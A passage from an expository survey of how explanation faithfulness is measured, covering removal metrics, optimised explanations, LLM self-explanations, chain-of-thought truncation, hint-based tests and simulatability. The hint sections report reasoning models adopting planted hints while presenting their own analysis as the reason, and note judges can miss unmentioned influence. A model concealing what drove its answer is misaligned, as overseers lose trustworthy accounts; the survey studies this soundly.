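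Anyone with access to the evaluator needs only one word, which they can find by trying the words in the review until one makes the evaluator return the desired label. Without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of the evaluator and chose words by majority vote. With a hundred words, the real evaluator's accuracy was 91.0%.

These high scores are fair in one respect, because the word "superb" is evidence that a review is positive, and EVAL-X measures such evidence. But the explanation method uses no information about the classifier except its predicted label, so it would give the same explanation for any two classifiers that agreed on the label, even if one of them relied on punctuation.

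### Searching for the best score

Hsia and colleagues changed the model while keeping the explanation fixed. Zhou and Shah instead searched for the explanation that scores best on a fixed model. They could do this because comprehensiveness and sufficiency are computed from only the model and the ranking of words, and the person writing the explanation already has both. Zhou and Shah call a metric with this property solvable.

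For their main experiment, they used a RoBERTa classifier on short film reviews and searched for the ranking with the largest gap between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They used a beam search, as Edin and colleagues later did for NAOPC, and kept the hundred best partial rankings at each step.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
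| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Removing one word at a time | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Gradients | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

The search scored best on both metrics and took 4.37 seconds per review, compared with 4.75 for LIME. When it kept only one partial ranking at each step, it still beat LIME and took 0.38 seconds. Zhou and Shah conclude that if these metrics define a good explanation, there is no reason to use LIME or SHAP, or to invent another method and hope it scores well.

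The usual objection is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once people optimise it. The search might have found rankings that exploit the formula, or word combinations that happen to confuse the classifier. Zhou and Shah looked for signs of both. The search also came first on a metric it had not optimised, the share of words that must be removed before the label changes (25.2%, against 28.1% for LIME). It was competitive but not best on two others. These results are only mildly reassuring, because these metrics also depend on how the same classifier responds when words are removed.

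To test whether the searched rankings scored well only because a few unusual word combinations confused the classifier, they added random noise to each ranking so that many words changed places. Rankings that depended on such combinations should then have scored much worse. The searched rankings' scores fell slightly faster than the others' on some metrics, but remained the highest on comprehensiveness even with a lot of noise. So the search found more than accidental combinations, at least for this classifier and for reviews that average 19 words.

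NAOPC has this circularity built in, because it scores every explanation against the best order the search could find. A normalized comprehensiveness of 1 means that the explanation did as well as that order.

### When the test resembles the method

Some explanation methods come close to optimizing a metric without any search. For example, removing one word at a time and recording the effect guarantees the maximum score on a metric that correlates importance with the effect of removing each word. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that this problem applies to removal tests in general. A removal test measures the importance of a group of words by altering them, so it is itself an attribution method, and using it to judge another method only measures how similar the two are.

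Ju and colleagues demonstrate this with three methods on film reviews. Leave-one-out deletes each word in turn. Marg replaces each word with likely alternatives from a language model. HEDGE scores spans of text by replacing everything around them with a padding token. They score all three methods with several versions of the test, each altering 20% of the words.

| Test | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
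|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, words deleted (higher is better) | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| AOPC, words replaced by a language model (higher is better) | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| Area under the curve, words deleted (lower is better) | **0.526** | 0.588 | 0.638 |
| Area under the curve, words replaced (lower is better) | 0.666 | **0.617** | 0.702 |
| AOPC, unimportant words padded (higher is better) | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |

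Each method does best on the test that most resembles it. The last row is a less fair comparison than the others, because it changes which words are altered as well as what replaces them. But the first four rows are enough to show that whether leave-one-out or Marg does better depends on whether the test deletes words or replaces them, not on which formula turns the results into a score.

The same problem affects Chan and colleagues' favourable results for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. LIME and word omission, two of their six sources of "faithful" explanations, delete words and measure the change in output, as the metrics do. But a method that resembles the metric doesn't always score well. In Zhou and Shah's comparison, removing one word at a time scored well below LIME and SHAP on comprehensiveness, even though it used the same operator as the metric. In a review that says "great,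 superb and beautiful", removing any one of the three words may change nothing, so the method gives them all low scores, even though removing them together, as comprehensiveness does, could change the output.

Ju and colleagues go too far when they conclude that researchers shouldn't use removal tests to compare attribution methods at all. Leave-one-out is a good way to find out what the model would do if a single word were absent, and it would be odd to penalize it for measuring the same thing as the test. The danger is that researchers may choose a test that favors their own method. A team that has invented a method based on replacing words will find it natural to evaluate it by replacement, and a reader who sees only the winning score can't know that deletion would have produced a different winner.

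### Training on the curves

Zhou and Shah answer the charge of circularity by arguing that a metric and a definition are the same thing used in two ways. If large drops in probability make an explanation good, then the explanation that produces the largest drops is good by definition, and finding it is as legitimate as solving an equation. The argument is sound, but it depends entirely on the definition.

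Møller, Ibragimov and Igel apply this reasoning to images in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (October 2026). They argue that if the insertion and deletion curves capture something desirable, the principled course is to optimise them directly. They write that, to their knowledge, nobody had done so before. However, Zhou and Shah's search had optimised much the same quantities for text.

Their method, Ra-NEM, attaches a second network to the frozen classifier and trains it to produce an importance map, so it doesn't need a new search for each image. Each training step picks a random number k, keeps the k pixels that the map ranks highest and hides the rest behind black, blur or noise. The second network scores better when the classifier still gives its original class a high probability. Because k varies, the map has to work at every point on the curve, not just at one cut-off. Gradients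 can't pass through a yes-or-no choice of the top k pixels, so Møller and colleagues use a smooth approximation with added random noise.

Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM, a network that predicts maps, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on another 1,000, with four classifiers. Averaged over the four, the insertion area minus the deletion area was 0.494 for Ra-NEM and 0.422 for RISE, the method introduced along with the two curves. Ra-NEM took 0.004 seconds per image, compared with almost 13 for RISE. Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers but only fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.139 below RISE. It predicts a map without testing that map on the image, and Møller and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes focuses on the wrong area.

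The Ra-NEM paper responds to the charge of overfitting with several further tests. In one, changing ResNet50's prediction required altering 16.8% of the image with Ra-NEM, against 24.2% with RISE. Adding slight noise to the image barely changed Ra-NEM's maps, while scrambling the classifier's weights changed them almost completely, as it should if the maps depend on the classifier. Ra-NEM also stayed ahead of RISE and Integrated Gradients on one classifier when the replacement for the hidden pixels varied.

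That last check is weaker than it looks because it used noise, black and blur, the same three replacements used to train Ra-NEM. A replacement not used in training, such as ROAD's filling from neighbouring pixels, would have been a better test. Stable maps are useful, but they can still be wrong. The alteration test, like the curves, hides pixels and measures the classifier's response.

Optimising the explanation for a fixed model is still much easier to defend than altering the model, as Hsia and colleagues did. Ra-NEM finds pixels whose removal lowers the classifier's confidence, but it can't create that effect. Optimisation can't show whether the classifier relies on those pixels in ordinary photographs, because that depends on how it responds to black squares and blur.

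However, once a method has been optimised on the curves, a high score on them shows only that the optimisation worked. Any further support has to come from information the method didn't have. Zhou and Shah point out that a planted cue provides this, because the explanation method has no access to the answer. They also recommend measuring whether explanations help people with a practical task, such as finding a spurious correlation during development. Møller and colleagues' main experiments include neither kind of test.

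## Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain its own answer by listing the words that mattered, giving its reasons in a paragraph, or writing out its reasoning before it answers. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness work for a list of words, because a researcher can delete those words or keep only those words. A sentence such as "the applicant's debts are too high" is harder to test, because it isn't part of the input and a researcher can't delete it.

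### Asking a model for its important words

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to classify film reviews and either rate the importance of every word or name only the most important ones. In "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education", ChatGPT rated "entertainment" and "education" 0.75, "Offers" and "rare" 0.5, and every other word zero. For the removal tests, the researchers sent the shortened reviews back to ChatGPT.

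On these tests, ChatGPT's own ratings did about as well as LIME and occlusion, which deletes one word at a time, although the three often disagreed about which words mattered. However, the tests used confidence numbers that ChatGPT wrote in its replies, such as 0.8 or 1.0, which Huang and colleagues found too coarse for a meaningful calculation. If ChatGPT writes 0.8 both with and without a word, the test records no effect, however much the word mattered. Similar scores are therefore weak evidence that the methods are equally faithful.

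The prompt also affects the score. In one version of the experiment, ChatGPT rated the words before it classified the review, so its classification could depend on those ratings. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations, partly because asking for an explanation can change how well a model performs the task. For a language model, the reference classifier is therefore the model together with its prompt. A researcher who uses one prompt to get the explanation and another to test the shortened texts is using two slightly different classifiers.

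*Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) tested four models that the researchers ran themselves, so they could read the probabilities directly. The models classified film reviews and looked for signs of forced labour in news articles. When an answer was correct, the researchers asked the model for the words that supported it, masked those words, and measured the probability of the answer again. They repeated the masking and measurement with words chosen by human annotators and with words identified by the attribution method LRP.

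The three kinds of rationale were about equally faithful. The models' rationales agreed with the annotators' much better than LRP's did, so the models' were more plausible than LRP's. But the annotators did not know how any of the models worked, and their rationales still scored about as well for faithfulness as the models' own. The test may therefore have given high scores to any words that are good evidence for the correct label, whoever chose them. Using only correct answers makes this more likely, because a model and a person are most likely to rely on the same evidence when the model is right.

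The rationales also differed in length. For one forced-labour category, Llama 3 selected 23% of the text and the annotators selected 5%. Brandl and Eberle applied the annotators' limit to LRP. Masking more words usually damages the prediction more, and Huang and Chan's controlled version of soft erasure addresses this problem for attributions.

*Mind the Gap* tested models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks. The passages the models selected as explanations largely matched human judgement but did not fully reflect the models' decisions. When the models altered an input to change their own prediction, the prediction did not always change. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) uses the same kind of check and requires a separate session so that the model can't see its earlier explanation.

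### Three factors named by newer models

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models on two invented business tasks. In one, the model matched a client to one of 13 financial advisors using 18 facts about the client. In the other, it rated from 1 to 5 the risk of a prompt that contained three or four risky passages of different types. The model also had to rank the three factors that had influenced it most.

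The researchers then tested one factor at a time. Necessity is the share of trials in which changing the factor changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share in which the answer stays the same when only that factor remains, so higher is better here. To measure sufficiency in the advisor task, they kept the list of advisors and marked the client's other 17 facts as unknown.

| | Advisor: necessity | Advisor: sufficiency | Risk: necessity | Risk: sufficiency |
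|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the stated order and the measured scores | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.431 | 0.580 |
| Responses in which an unnamed factor scored above the weakest named one | 57.6% | 58.1% | 25.8% | 8.9% |

The second row makes the advisor explanations look worse than they are, because it compares the best of 15 unnamed facts with the worst of three named ones. The three named facts had an average necessity of 0.584, and the three highest-scoring unnamed facts averaged 0.561. The researchers chose those unnamed facts after seeing the test results, so the models did much better than random selection, but they still left out facts that mattered about as much as the ones they named.

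In the risk task, the models named jailbreak attempts (passages meant to bypass a model's safety rules) most often, but harmful requests had more effect on the ratings. Someone who used the explanations to decide which risks to monitor would have prioritized the wrong ones. More reasoning improved the choice of factors. With GPT-5.4 on the advisor task, the share of responses that left out a more sufficient factor fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest setting. The order of the named factors didn't improve as steadily.

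Pawar and colleagues did not test whether the three factors are sufficient together, which is what sufficiency measures for an ordinary rationale. An advisor match might depend on the combination of age and wealth, in which case neither would be sufficient alone, even though the explanation named both.

Models can also misjudge whether an input is sufficient. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), models that process images and text stated whether an incomplete input was sufficient. On a film-genre task, models with reasoning turned on called 24.1% of the inputs insufficient, but restoring the missing part changed 78.4% of their answers.

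### Self-consistent sufficiency

To test whether a prose explanation is sufficient, a researcher needs other inputs that fit it. When the explanation is a set of words, the researcher can create these inputs by keeping those words and changing the rest of the text. No such rule exists for a prose explanation like "the applicant's debts exceed half of her income". Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, have the model being explained write the inputs.

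1. The model answers the original input and writes an explanation.
2. It receives the explanation and writes other inputs that could have led to the same one.
3. It answers each of these new inputs.
4. The researchers compare the new answers with the original answer.

Suppose a model refuses an applicant a loan, and its explanation is that the applicant's debts exceed half of their income. The model then generates ten other applicants whose debts also exceed half of their income. If it refuses all ten, the explanation is sufficient. If it accepts the four who have held their jobs for many years, the explanation left out something that affects the decision.

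Whether an explanation is sufficient depends on which applicants are possible. The explanation about debt could be sufficient at a bank where every applicant has just started a job, but not at another bank. Nguyen and colleagues prove that whenever the model's output can vary among inputs that fit an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another. They use the model's own distribution of inputs, and call the result self-consistent sufficiency.

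Explanations written by language models generally scored as insufficient. The scores were only weakly related to the model's size, its accuracy or how uncertain its outputs were, so larger or more accurate models can't be expected to give more sufficient explanations. The scores agreed with tests for specific, planted influences where those tests applied. The highest and lowest scores could be predicted from the model's internal state at the last token, which might help developers detect insufficient explanations.

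The failures are striking because the test is easy to pass. When the model generates applicants with high debts, it may also give them other traits it associates with refusal, which would make the explanation look more complete than it is. An explanation that gives away the answer could also score well. If the explanation is "I refused because she is a bad risk", the model will probably generate bad risks and refuse them all. Label encoding creates a similar problem for classifiers trained on selected features.

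In this test, the explained model writes the explanation, generates the perturbed inputs, and serves as the reference classifier. Using the model to generate the perturbed inputs avoids the garbled inputs that deletion produces, but the score then also depends on how well the model can write inputs that fit a description.

"Sufficiency" sometimes means something else in this literature. *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective* (2026) defines it as an explanation's ability to justify the correct answer. By that definition, a faithful account of how a model reached a wrong answer could be insufficient.

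### Cutting the reasoning short

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the answer depends on this text. They cut the reasoning short at successive points, made the model answer from what was left, and recorded how often this answer matched the model's answer after the full reasoning.

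The table shows invented results for two models.

| Share of the reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area over the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: same final answer | 40% | 55% | 70% | 90% | 100% | 0.288 |
| Model B: same final answer | 90% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.025 |

The last column is the area between the curve and the 100% line, with the points joined by straight lines. Model A's answer often changes as it is given more of its reasoning, so the area is large. Model B nearly always gives its final answer before it is given any of the reasoning, so the reasoning probably did little to produce that answer. The calculation resembles AOPC, except that it removes text from the end instead of in order of importance, and counts changed answers instead of measuring drops in probability.

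However, model B might just be better at the task. A model that can answer an easy question without any reasoning will give the same answer at every cut. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) make this objection in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*. They examined a simpler version of the score that compares only the two ends of the curve, the answers given with the full reasoning and with none. A weak model that favours option A whatever the question will also give matching answers, so they corrected for such preferences. After the correction, the score was strongly correlated with accuracy (R² = 0.74), and more accurate models looked less faithful.

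The objection is serious for comparisons between models, where it resembles the problem with raw AOPC. It does less to weaken the claim that model B didn't need its reasoning, which may well be true. But reasoning that a model didn't need can still describe its decision correctly, just as someone who knows at once that 17 is prime can give an accurate reason afterwards.

Comparing two explanations for the same model removes the effect of accuracy, as Zaman and Srivastava did with their edited models. Even then, the test of cutting the reasoning short did well on fact-checking for only one of their two models, so accuracy isn't its only problem.

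*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) instead compares the input words behind a model's answer with those behind its explanation, for more than 85,000 decisions. Agreement between the two was largely unrelated to whether the answer was correct, so a score for written explanations doesn't have to track accuracy. However, this score relies on LIME and a gradient method to find the important words, and faithfulness scores are supposed to check such methods.

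### Three judges and the same 10,276 answers

A different test checks whether a model's explanation mentions something the researcher added to influence its answer. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option when the hint is present, the hint probably caused the switch. A judge then reads the chain of thought and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

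Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three judges to the same set of answers. Twelve models with freely available weights, ranging from 7 billion to 1 trillion parameters, answered 498 questions with five types of hint, all pointing to wrong options. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. The judges were:

- a pattern matcher, which searches for 38 kinds of phrase such as "the professor suggested"
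- a panel of three language models, which votes on the cases that the pattern matcher doesn't catch
- Claude Sonnet 4, which decides whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

The pattern matcher rated 74.4% of the cases as faithful, the panel 82.6% and Sonnet 69.7%. The panel's figure had to be at least as high as the pattern matcher's, because the panel can only add cases to those the pattern matcher has already accepted. The comparison between the panel and Sonnet is therefore more informative.

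| Model | Pattern matcher | With panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4 | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.4 | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5 | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 93.2 | 96.0 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 85.5 | 91.2 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5 | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 67.6 | 75.1 | 62.8 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 37.5 | 67.4 | 60.9 |
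| OLMo-3-7B | 70.9 | 80.2 | 56.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 55.1 | 66.5 | 56.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5 | 37.1 | 39.7 |

The panel ranks Qwen3.5-27B first and OLMo-3.1-32B ninth, while Sonnet ranks them seventh and third. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.67, but with only twelve models the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90.

The amount of disagreement depends on the hint. A sycophancy hint attributes the answer to someone the model might defer to, such as a professor. A consistency hint tells the model that it gave this answer before. Metadata hints put the answer in data attached to the question, grader hints put it in grading code, and unethical hints present it as improperly obtained information. Cohen's kappa, in the last column, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

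| Hint | Cases | Faithful, with panel | Faithful, Sonnet | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

For sycophancy hints, the panel and Sonnet agreed on 56.5% of cases. They would have agreed on about 54% if they had assigned labels at random at the same overall rates. In nearly all the disagreements, the panel rated the case faithful and Sonnet did not (883 cases, compared with 2 in which only Sonnet did).

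Young's results by hint type for the pattern matcher average 81.9% when weighted by the number of cases, but the reported overall figure is 74.4%. The results for the panel and Sonnet match their reported overall figures, so the main comparison isn't affected.

### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

Young traces the disagreement to two meanings of "acknowledge". In a typical sycophancy case, the model writes that the professor suggested B, then writes that its own careful analysis of the chemistry also leads to B. The pattern matcher rates the reasoning faithful because it mentions the professor's suggestion. Sonnet rates it unfaithful on the grounds that the model presents its own analysis as the reason and mentions the professor only in passing.

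Young considers both readings defensible. The mention may be enough for someone who monitors a model for outside influence, because it shows where to look. But the text is misleading as an account of the decision. The model had chosen a different option before the hint appeared, so its claim to have reached B independently is doubtful. Sonnet's stricter standard is closer to faithfulness in the sense of an accurate account.

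A model that listed everything in its prompt would pass a mention test every time without showing what had affected its answer. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* examines the tradeoff between concise and comprehensive explanations across 75 models, and how far people can game the metrics.

Sonnet's standard can be too generous in other cases. When a model wrote that D seemed "most consistent with the expected format", Sonnet classified this as an implicit reference to a metadata hint, but the pattern matcher found no reference. No people labelled the cases, so the experiment can't show which judge is more often right. All three judges see only the written reasoning, so they can't measure how much a model's answer depends on a hint that the reasoning never mentions.

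The best-known figure from such a test is 39%, the rate at which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). Young's judges gave the same model 91.6%, 94.8% and 74.8%. The gap can't be attributed to the judges alone, because the two studies used different prompts and different versions of DeepSeek-R1. Chen and colleagues also used a version of Claude Sonnet as the judge, as Young did for the 74.8% figure, so results from similar judges can differ by 36 points when the rest of the test differs. The figures may also cover different hints. Young describes the 39% in one place as the rate for sycophancy hints and elsewhere as the rate for hints in general, while the three newer figures cover all five types. The comparison therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1 became more honest or that either study is wrong.

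### How a judge differs from a reference classifier

A reference classifier returns a probability for an altered input, whereas a judge reads the explanation itself and returns a label. In the hint test, the explained model's switch to the hinted answer is the evidence of influence, and the judge only decides whether the explanation mentions that influence.

An outside reference classifier may rely on different evidence than the explained model does, as G did with the pneumonia report. A judge may apply a different definition of faithfulness or overlook a sentence. The panel in Young's experiment, for example, received only the first 4,000 characters of the reasoning.

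The model being explained is the natural reference classifier for a removal test, but no judge is an equally natural choice for deciding whether a chain of thought is faithful. If the explained model labelled its own chain of thought, it would just be another judge with its own definition of faithfulness.

In both cases, the score depends on the scoring model as well as the explanation. Changing the scoring model can reverse a ranking even when the explanations stay the same, as it did with "portable" and "consolidation" and with Qwen3.5-27B. Patil's use of logistic regression to check which words an explanation mentions has the same weakness. Young recommends publishing the judge's full prompt, using at least two judges, and reporting the range of results. This costs little, since Sonnet labelled all 10,276 cases for $48.99.

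### Using an explanation to predict the model

A second model can use an explanation to predict what the explained model will do next, instead of labelling the explanation. Like a judge, this predictor reads the text, but researchers can check its predictions against the explained model's actual answers.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that tests based on hints become less useful as models improve, because fewer models fall for the hints. Their own test uses ordinary records, such as those of heart patients. The explained model (which they call the "reference model") diagnoses one patient and explains its answer. A predictor then sees a second patient who differs in one or two respects and predicts the explained model's diagnosis, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation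 delivers:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen 3 32B, average accuracy rose from 71.2% to 81.4%, which removed 36% of the errors. Across 18 models and seven datasets, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

The result depends on the predictor. The last column below follows from the two accuracies.

| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Share of errors removed |
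|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
| gemma-3-27B-it | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| gemini-3-flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

Better predictors benefit less from explanations, even after normalization. One reason is that weak predictors overestimate how often the explained model's answer changes. When that model gave both patients the same answer, Qwen3-32B predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as the explanation correcting a bias in the predictor. But any text that makes the predictor more likely to repeat the first answer could produce that part of the gain, whether or not it describes how the explained model decides.

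The five predictors ranked the 18 models fairly consistently, with an agreement of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement rose to 0.95 between groups of four predictors, but any two such groups share three members, so some of that agreement comes from the overlap.

To test whether models' explanations reflect self-knowledge, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. The other four families also did better with their own, by 1.7 to 3.0 points. This consistent advantage supports the claim that models have some self-knowledge, but around nine-tenths of the benefit came from information that a different model could supply.

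Some explanations also failed seriously in ways the averages don't show. With 6% to 15% of explanations, all five predictors were wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men and explained that it avoids active intervention. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Across the moral dilemmas, explanations from several small models made predictions worse.

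*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used the same approach to compare attributions with written explanations. Three models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
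|---|---|---|---|
| Most important words, by attribution | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Most important sentence, by attribution | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Chain of thought written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

With DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor for Llama 3, chain of thought still gave the largest gain, but it fell to 17.9 points. Much of the gain seems to come from information about the passage. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage didn't mention the Office of Eastern Medicine, and the next question was when that office was founded. The predictor could work out that the model would decline to answer without knowing how it makes decisions. Llama's reasoning also improved predictions of the other two models, by an average of 18.2 points.

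Hong and Roth then replaced the predictor with a small model trained on the explained model's answers and explanations. The results agreed with those of the first test for chain of thought, but only weakly or not at all for the attributions. A sentence that helps GPT-5 mini make an immediate prediction may therefore be of little use for training another model.

Their earlier paper, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), tested both people and language models as predictors. How much explanations help also depends on the task. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), explanations helped users predict news summaries but left much more room for improvement with medical suggestions.

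## What the scores say about a model's reasoning

Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and AOPC depend only on a model's outputs, yet many readers take them as evidence of how the model reached its answer. Whether the scores are such evidence depends on the explanation's claim, because outputs are good evidence for some claims about a model and no evidence for others.

### Behaviour and internal computation

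Removal scores cannot distinguish programs that always give the same answer but reach it differently. Suppose two programs classify a film review as positive if it contains "superb" or "wonderful". Program A looks for "superb" first and stops if it finds it, while program B looks for "wonderful" first and stops if it finds that. The programs give the same answer for every review, so removing words affects them equally and all their removal scores are identical. But when a review contains both words, the explanation "it decided from the word 'superb'" is true of A and false of B.

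*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for detectors that label a language model's written reasoning as faithful or unfaithful. The reasoning may produce the answer in one model and merely accompany it in another. If both models respond the same way to every intervention, a detector that uses only those responses can't tell them apart. The theorem follows almost directly from its premise, since identical data must lead to identical labels.

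Access to a model's internal states removes this obstacle but doesn't guarantee a reliable test. Mohammad and colleagues built a detector that uses those states, and its results were more stable than those of any single existing detector. But it returned no result for 51% of cases, and it was almost matched by combining four runs of an ordinary detector with different random seeds.

One reply is that many users need to know only how a model behaves. A hospital worried about a scanner label needs to know whether the diagnosis would change without the label. It doesn't need to know the order in which the network processes the image. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, made this a principle. As *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* describes it, two networks that give the same output for every input should receive identical attributions,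 however differently they work inside. By this principle, programs A and B should have the same explanation, and an explanation of A that named only "superb" would be wrong.

The reply is convincing for the hospital, but even there it assumes that the two programs agree on every input, and a real test covers only a few. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) distinguishes between models that make similar predictions, models that also respond similarly when parts of the input change, and models that share internal mechanisms. Two models can make the same predictions while relying on different parts of the input. Removal tests can detect this only if they include an alteration to which the models respond differently.

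The reply doesn't help someone who needs to know the mechanism. An engineer who wants to repair program A has to know which line of code produced the answer. A scientist may want to learn from a model how a disease works, which is harder still. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, accept that a model's record of good predictions is reason enough to trust its further predictions. But they argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model doesn't show how the phenomenon works, because the model may reach the right answers by a different mechanism. Evidence for the phenomenon's mechanism has to come from other sources, such as experiments on the phenomenon or established theory.

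### Features that help without being evidence

A model can also depend on a feature that is unrelated to the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two measurements, X₁ and X₂, and a target Y that is either 1 or −1. X₂ is unrelated to Y but contaminates the other measurement, so that X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model adds the two measurements, which cancels the contamination and gives Y exactly.

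Suppose Y is 1 and X₂ is 3. Then X₁ is −2, and the model correctly returns −2 + 3 = 1. If X₂ is removed by setting it to zero, the model returns −2 and the predicted class changes. An explanation that names X₂ therefore scores well on a removal test, although X₂ alone is useless for predicting Y.

Haufe and colleagues call such features suppressor variables. In their medical example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally varies with age, so a model may need the patient's age to judge whether a reading is unusual. A doctor who saw "age" in the explanation could easily conclude, wrongly, that older patients are at greater risk.

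Haufe and colleagues count this against removal-based scores, because explanations that highlight suppressors score well. But the score describes the model correctly, since the model does need the patient's age. It shouldn't be treated as evidence about the disease. Similarly, if an auditor finds that a hiring model's output changes when the applicant's sex is removed, the model may be favouring one sex or using the information to correct other features that differ between the sexes. The auditor would have to investigate further to tell which.

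### Redundant features

Programs A and B are also a problem for readers who care only about behaviour. The table compares an OR model like A and B, which outputs 1 if either of two features is present, with an AND model, which outputs 1 only if both are. Both features are present in the original input.

| Rationale | OR: comprehensiveness | OR: sufficiency | AND: comprehensiveness | AND: sufficiency |
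|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the OR model, removing x₁ doesn't change the prediction, so the rationale "x₁" has a comprehensiveness of 0, the worst score here. Its sufficiency is also 0, the best score, because x₁ alone is enough to produce the prediction. Neither score shows whether the model used x₁. If x₁ is "superb", program A decided from that word alone and program B never looked for it, yet both have these scores.

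The AND model can lead to the opposite mistakes. A rationale that names only x₁ gets a perfect comprehensiveness score, although it leaves out half of what the prediction needs. It also gets the worst sufficiency score, even though the model uses x₁. This is why the AOPC ranges of Edin and colleagues' OR and AND models don't overlap.

Testing the features in groups reveals the redundancy. If removing either feature alone has no effect but removing both does, each can substitute for the other. With two features, this takes four runs of the model. A twenty-word sentence has more than a million combinations of words, so evaluators test only a few and can miss a substitute that the explanation doesn't mention. Even testing every combination would not distinguish program A from program B.

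### Three assumptions about faithfulness

Whether these cases count against the scores depends on what "faithful" means. Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent formal definition in the literature, but they identified three assumptions behind the tests researchers were using.

1. **The model assumption.** Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. A method that explains two such models differently is therefore unfaithful, and so is an explanation that leads to different decisions from the model's own.
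2. **The prediction assumption.** A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs.
3. **The linearity assumption.** Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. Under certain circumstances, heatmaps can then be faithful.

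Removal tests depend on the third assumption, which the OR and AND models violate because the effect of one feature depends on the other. Programs A and B violate the first. Jacovi and Goldberg describe these as working assumptions in the field and don't necessarily endorse them.

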